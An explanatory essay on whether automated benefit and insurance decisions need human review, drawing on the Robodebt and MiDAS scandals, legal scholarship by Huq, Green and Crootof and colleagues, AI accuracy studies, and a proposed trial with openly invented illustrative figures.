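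An early estimate put the share of Robodebt notices that were wrong or greatly overstated at more than 20%. That estimate concerns the amounts people owed, but the debts also had a legal fault. The Social Security Act did not allow the department to raise a debt based only on income averaging, so such a debt was invalid even if the amount happened to be right.

The department stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019. The government then decided to cancel every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A first class-action settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New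 Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the program's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. One aim, according to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. Unlike the old system, MiDAS did not require a person to review accusations of fraud.

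*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how MiDAS flagged a claim as suspicious and sent the claimant an automated questionnaire, often to a mailbox that nobody checked. If the claimant didn't answer, MiDAS charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute. Suspected fraud cases rose fivefold, and the agency's income from these cases grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, so managers had a reason not to ask whether the accusations were true.

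The state later reviewed the cases twice.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| First, partial review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Later review: software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Later review: some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Writers often quote the 93% figure, and Crootof and colleagues compare it with the 44% to show the value of a human check. Comparing 85% with 44% is fairer, since both come from the later review. Even that comparison does not measure what the staff contributed, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and "some involvement" could mean very little. The process also wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people in cases where staff were involved, which weakens the case for human review.

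MiDAS is a rare case where an overturn rate can be compared with a review that did not depend on who appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, which suggests that 92% of the findings were wrong. The later review found that about 70% of appealed and unappealed findings combined were wrong. The appeals overstated the error rate, but most of the unappealed findings must have been wrong too. The same may not be true of insurance denials, but the case shows that a very large number of errors can go unnoticed when people don't appeal.

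The agency stopped purely automated fraud findings in September 2015. Under an agreement that a federal judge approved in January 2017, it had to stop collecting in any case that staff had not individually reviewed and confirmed, the Associated Press (2017) reported. It also refunded about $21 million. A separate $20 million settlement for the harm to people won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

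### A missing reviewer and a bad rule

Both scandals involved a faulty rule as well as a missing review, though people often cite them as arguments for keeping a human in the loop. The table changes the rule and the review one at a time.

| | Careful reviewer, same rule | Corrected rule, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | She catches debts that payslips contradict, if she may ask for payslips. Debts based on averages alone remain unlawful | Most of the false debts never arise |
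| MiDAS | She notices missing data and unanswered questionnaires before the agency takes any money | Silence no longer counts as fraud, but corrupt data still produces some false accusations |

Robodebt's averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. BTW Media, a small technology outlet, points out that Robodebt began with a manual phase in 2015 and that later versions involved more staff. The debts continued anyway. The main remedy for Robodebt was therefore to change the rule, while in Michigan individual review could have prevented much more of the damage. The royal commission recommended a clear path to review, a consistent legal framework for automation, and a body to audit it.

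### A person for every serious denial

Aziz Huq, a law professor who opposes a general right to a human decision, retells a story that supports one. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one conscientious official looked into the result.

The argument from individual judgment is that a system can be right about people in general but wrong about a particular person because it has no field for a relevant fact. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct it.

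Supporters also want someone to be accountable, and they think a serious refusal should come from a person who has listened. They argue that software has no standing to tell a patient that her pain is bearable because, unlike a human reviewer, it can never be ill and face the same denial. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly argue that the case for replacing flawed humans overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

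These are good reasons for a careful review, but much weaker reasons for a mere signature. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has no time to listen to anyone, and she may also take the blame for a system she could not change. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing navigation system had contributed to the accident. Crootof and colleagues note that nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced any known consequences.

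In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons for this right in European data protection law, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He would protect people's agency through other legal mechanisms rather than rely on a human in the loop alone.

Huq doubts that a human decision is always more respectful than an automated one. People who claim welfare often feel stigmatized, and some might prefer a program that does not judge them. That is plausible for someone filling in a form, but less so for a patient like Carol Clemens, who had something to explain and could barely speak when she was told that her care would end.

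### People for appeals only

If software makes the first decisions and people hear the appeals, experts spend their time on disputed cases. Most applicants get a fast answer, and the person who hears the appeal also has the applicant's account, which a first reviewer often lacks. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process. They want this right in addition to rules that govern the system as a whole, so their argument does not depend on removing the first reviewer.

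Appeals are a weak safeguard because few people appeal. Suppose 100 denials are wrong and patients contest them at the 2024 Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%. Even if every appeal succeeded, only 11 or 12 errors would be corrected. A reviewer who caught 40% of wrong denials before they were sent would correct 40. Appeals alone would match that only if at least 40% of wrongly denied patients appealed.

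Appeals also depend on people knowing about the decision. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects more generally that a right to intervention afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the means to use that right.

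In Australia, people did appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. These decisions cancelled only individual debts, so the department could accept them and keep the scheme running. In 2019, Deanna Amato challenged her debt in a Federal Court test case, and the government finally admitted that the scheme was unlawful, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

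The person hearing the appeal must also be able to change the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers of some current Australian decisions, even at the independent tribunal, can only order another assessment by the same system. If this is accurate, a person can appeal and be reassessed repeatedly without a human ever deciding the case.

Letting software decide first is easiest to defend when a mistake is reversible and the person loses nothing while waiting. A platform can restore a deleted post. An agency can keep paying a benefit until the appeal ends, though this costs money if the claimant turns out to be ineligible. But if a patient has already gone home and fallen, a successful appeal cannot undo the fall.

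### Proof that the whole system works

Green thinks the debate focuses too much on the person at the end of the process. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents on two disputed risk-scoring tools. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require an official to keep discretion over the result, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

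Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they accept bad recommendations and override good ones. He also finds that the policies still look like protection, so agencies feel safe adopting faulty tools, and the blame for errors moves from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but reasoned that judges could disagree with the score. Green argues that a tool that needs frequent overrides should be fixed or abandoned.

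Green instead proposes institutional oversight. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human review it plans will work. It would then have to open the proposal to public examination and get democratic approval before using the tool. A health agency could still have doctors check denials, but it would first have to show that those doctors catch errors.

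Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing the work accordingly. The two sets of strengths can't be expected to add up, because automation changes what the person does and often leaves her with tasks people do badly, such as staying alert while nothing happens.

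But they think Green's test of accuracy misses some of what people are for. They list nine roles:

- correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation
- taking over when the system breaks down
- giving reasons
- protecting the dignity of the person affected
- bearing responsibility
- standing in as proof that something was done, or for human values
- slowing the process down
- keeping a job in human hands
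- connecting the system with its users

A reviewer who doesn't catch errors might still be worth having for another role. For example, a clinician who explains a refusal by phone can help the patient learn which record to send. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's role and then regulate the training, screen design and workload it requires, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

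Green's factual claim now looks too sweeping, because loan evaluators and child-welfare workers in later or parallel research improved on the machine under some conditions. He acknowledges the child-welfare result himself. His demand for evidence still holds, since an agency would have to show that those conditions are present. Deciding who should judge that evidence is harder. Michigan's agency proclaimed MiDAS a success, and Australian governments defended Robodebt for years. Institutional approval protects people only if someone outside the institution can see the data and refuse approval. Green writes about governments, which answer to voters. A private insurer does not, so a regulator would have to give the approval.

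Even a well-tested system will be used on patients unlike anyone in the test. Green makes a strong case against using reviewers to excuse a bad tool, but the argument is weaker when a few good reviewers work alongside a good tool.

### A machine with fewer errors than the official

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers whether anyone is entitled to a person's judgment when a machine would do better. He looks at government decisions made often enough to leave plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. He argues that, since people design and train every such system, the supposed right can only mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone.

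Huq then rejects four grounds for it. The first is accuracy. American due process requires only that a procedure keep errors acceptably low overall, and machines often make fewer errors than people on prediction tasks. Huq cites a study in which a machine-led process could have cut the share of released domestic-violence defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%. The second is the wish to take part and give reasons, which he thinks existing law protects much less than people suppose. In a criminal trial, for instance, the right to counsel mostly lets defendants choose who will speak for them.

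Third, Huq challenges the idea that everyone deserves an individual decision. If a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen at that moment. Someone in another room who guesses blue is relying on the odds, and would guess the same if the screen were red. Huq accepts that this difference matters for blame and for deterring misconduct, but most government uses of machine learning are predictions, for which the odds may work better.

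The fourth ground is the effect on society, such as officials' excessive trust in machines or the growing power of whoever owns the data. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks audits and limits on concentrated power would address them better than a right that individuals must each invoke on their own. He ends by suggesting a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which is broader than calibration in the statistical sense. It means roughly that the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet accepted standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his argument as a call for better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

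Huq's argument is serious, because human officials can be overworked and inconsistent, and people can wait months for their decisions. One part of it is now out of date, because Huq saw no strong evidence in 2020 that people over-trust machine-learning tools, and experiments have since provided some.

Huq's own limits on his argument matter most for health insurance. He would not use a machine where the training data is poor, where no measurable outcome captures the goal, or where the decision has an ethical component. Medical necessity can fail all three tests, because past denials are unreliable labels, length of stay is not the same as recovery, and someone has to judge how much risk a patient should bear at home. The laptop example also works against him here. A forecast that most patients recover in 14 days is a guess made without looking at the individual patient, and Medicare Advantage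 requires the plan to look at that patient's circumstances. Huq's argument is much stronger for a question like whether an applicant's income falls below a fixed limit.

### How accurate is AI at these decisions?

General medical results are a poor guide to whether AI can review denials without a qualified human. In a blinded comparison that OpenAI shared in July 2026, physicians found no flaws in about 20% to 25% of the answers from its model GPT-5.6, but in only about one in ten of those that physicians had written. The investor Marc Andreessen then claimed that AI was already a better doctor than almost any human (Recamara, 2026, *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*). The comparison did not test whether the model could apply a plan's criteria to a patient's file, and it did not measure wrong denials. A model that answers medical questions well could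 still miss a nursing note that decides a case.

Legal experiments are closer to the task. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the lower court had followed precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

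This supports Huq's suspicion that officials respond to things the law tells them to ignore. But the experiment measured what influenced the decisions, and no panel judged which were correct. The model also received a tidy set of facts, which a utilization reviewer seldom does. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failures would be weak evidence about current models. The finding that it was consistent will probably hold up better.

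Benefit decisions show how hard it is to choose a standard. Charette describes an automated system that rated veterans' disabilities for the US government. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings, although the system awarded considerably more than human raters would have. Either the software was too generous or the raters were too strict, and neither a comparison of the two nor the low override rate can show which.

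Nevada has planned to use generative AI for appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the software, the agency would investigate. Checking disagreements is a sensible way to find software faults, but the agency should check some agreements too, or referees will learn that they can avoid an investigation by signing. Five minutes is also too short to read most hearing transcripts, so much of the time saved would come from referees not reading them.

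### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes in which the parties have agreed to a decision based only on documents. The software analyzes the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

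These conditions favor automation because both sides choose the procedure, the dispute is normally about money, and no one has to judge whether a witness is credible. The association still kept a person in charge of the award. A patient facing a denial has not chosen the procedure and may lose something money cannot replace. The association's decision does not show how much the arbitrator adds, because the arbitrator starts from the machine's draft and could be anchored by it. It would be more informative to know how many drafts arbitrators change and whether the changes are improvements.

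### A trial that could settle part of the argument

A direct test would compare a reviewer alone, AI alone and a reviewer with AI on the same difficult requests. An independent research group would randomly select 1,000 complex requests that the plan had received but not yet decided. Each request would go through all three arms, with a different reviewer in each of the two human arms so that nobody saw a case twice. Reviewers would work with their usual caseload and time limits, since unlimited time would make them look better than they are in practice.

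Three specialists would separately decide what the right answer was, without seeing any of the other decisions. They should be able to call the treating doctor, because with only the plan's file they would mark all three arms as correct whenever the file left out a decisive fact. The researchers should separately report cases that split the specialists two to one, because the "error" there may be an ordinary difference of opinion. At half an hour per file, the panel would need 1,500 hours.

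The table shows invented results. The panel has found that 700 requests deserved approval, 70 of them from patients who live alone, and that 300 deserved denial. The costs are the same illustrative ones used for the referral threshold: $8,000 for a wrong denial, $3,000 for a wrong approval and $60 for a review.

| Arm | Wrong denials | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials among the 70 who live alone | Total cost |
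|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer alone | 56 | 45 | 6 | $643,000 |
| AI alone | 35 | 30 | 14 | $370,000 |
| Reviewer with AI | 28 | 36 | 5 | $392,000 |

A plan that looked only at the last column would dismiss its reviewers. It would then wrongly refuse 20% of the deserving patients who live alone, compared with about 3% of the others. If the plan instead sent a reviewer only the 100 requests from people who live alone, it would pay $6,000 for reviews and avoid nine wrong denials. If wrong approvals stayed the same, the total would fall to $304,000, the lowest of all. A trial that reported only averages would not show which cases need a reviewer, which is often the useful question.

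The researchers would also have to account for chance. The difference between 35 and 28 wrong denials is one percentage point, with a margin of error of up to about two points, so they could not conclude from these figures that adding a reviewer reduced wrong denials overall. With separate groups of patients, detecting a true difference that small would take nearly 7,000 deserving requests in each group. The gap between 20% and 3% is far too large to be due to chance, provided the researchers had named that group of patients in advance instead of searching for one afterwards.

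No patient should receive an AI-only denial during this stage, and several states would forbid it. The decisions would not take effect, and the plan would handle the requests as usual. The researchers would then measure delay by randomly assigning live requests to reviewers with or without AI and recording how long patients waited for care, including time spent on appeals. The live stage should last at least several months, because reviewers may check the software carefully in the first week but hardly check it by the twentieth week.

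### What better accuracy would leave unanswered

If such trials kept finding that AI alone made half as many wrong denials as doctors, in every group of patients, there would be little safety reason to have a doctor confirm each denial. Complaints that reviewers are tired, rushed or inconsistent would then be reasons to let the AI decide. People who still wanted a human to decide would be accepting extra wrong denials for the sake of some other goal, and they should say what that goal is and how many they would accept for it.

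Accuracy would not fix a bad rule. If Robodebt had divided every income by 26 without error, it would still have issued unlawful debts. Accuracy also does not settle how much risk a frail patient should bear to keep premiums down.

Insurers would still profit from refusing claims even if the model were better, so the case for making them liable for wrong denials would remain. Liability would also meet much of the demand for accountability, since a company can be made to pay even if no clinician signed the denial letter.

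The wish to be heard is harder to satisfy. Some patients want a person to consider their explanation even if the answer stays the same, and a low error rate doesn't meet that wish. How much weight it deserves is a moral question, and Huq would still disagree with Solove and Matsumi about it even if they had the same data. An appeal to a person who has time to listen might satisfy many of these patients and cost less than human review of every denial.

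Insurers that use the same model can also share its errors. If one doctor misunderstands childhood epilepsy, a second doctor may not. But if most insurers used the same model and it misclassified a child's condition, each of them could refuse the child's claim, and changing plans among them would not help. Even a model with a lower error rate than any single doctor could leave a few patients without recourse, unless someone who does not depend on it can review their cases.
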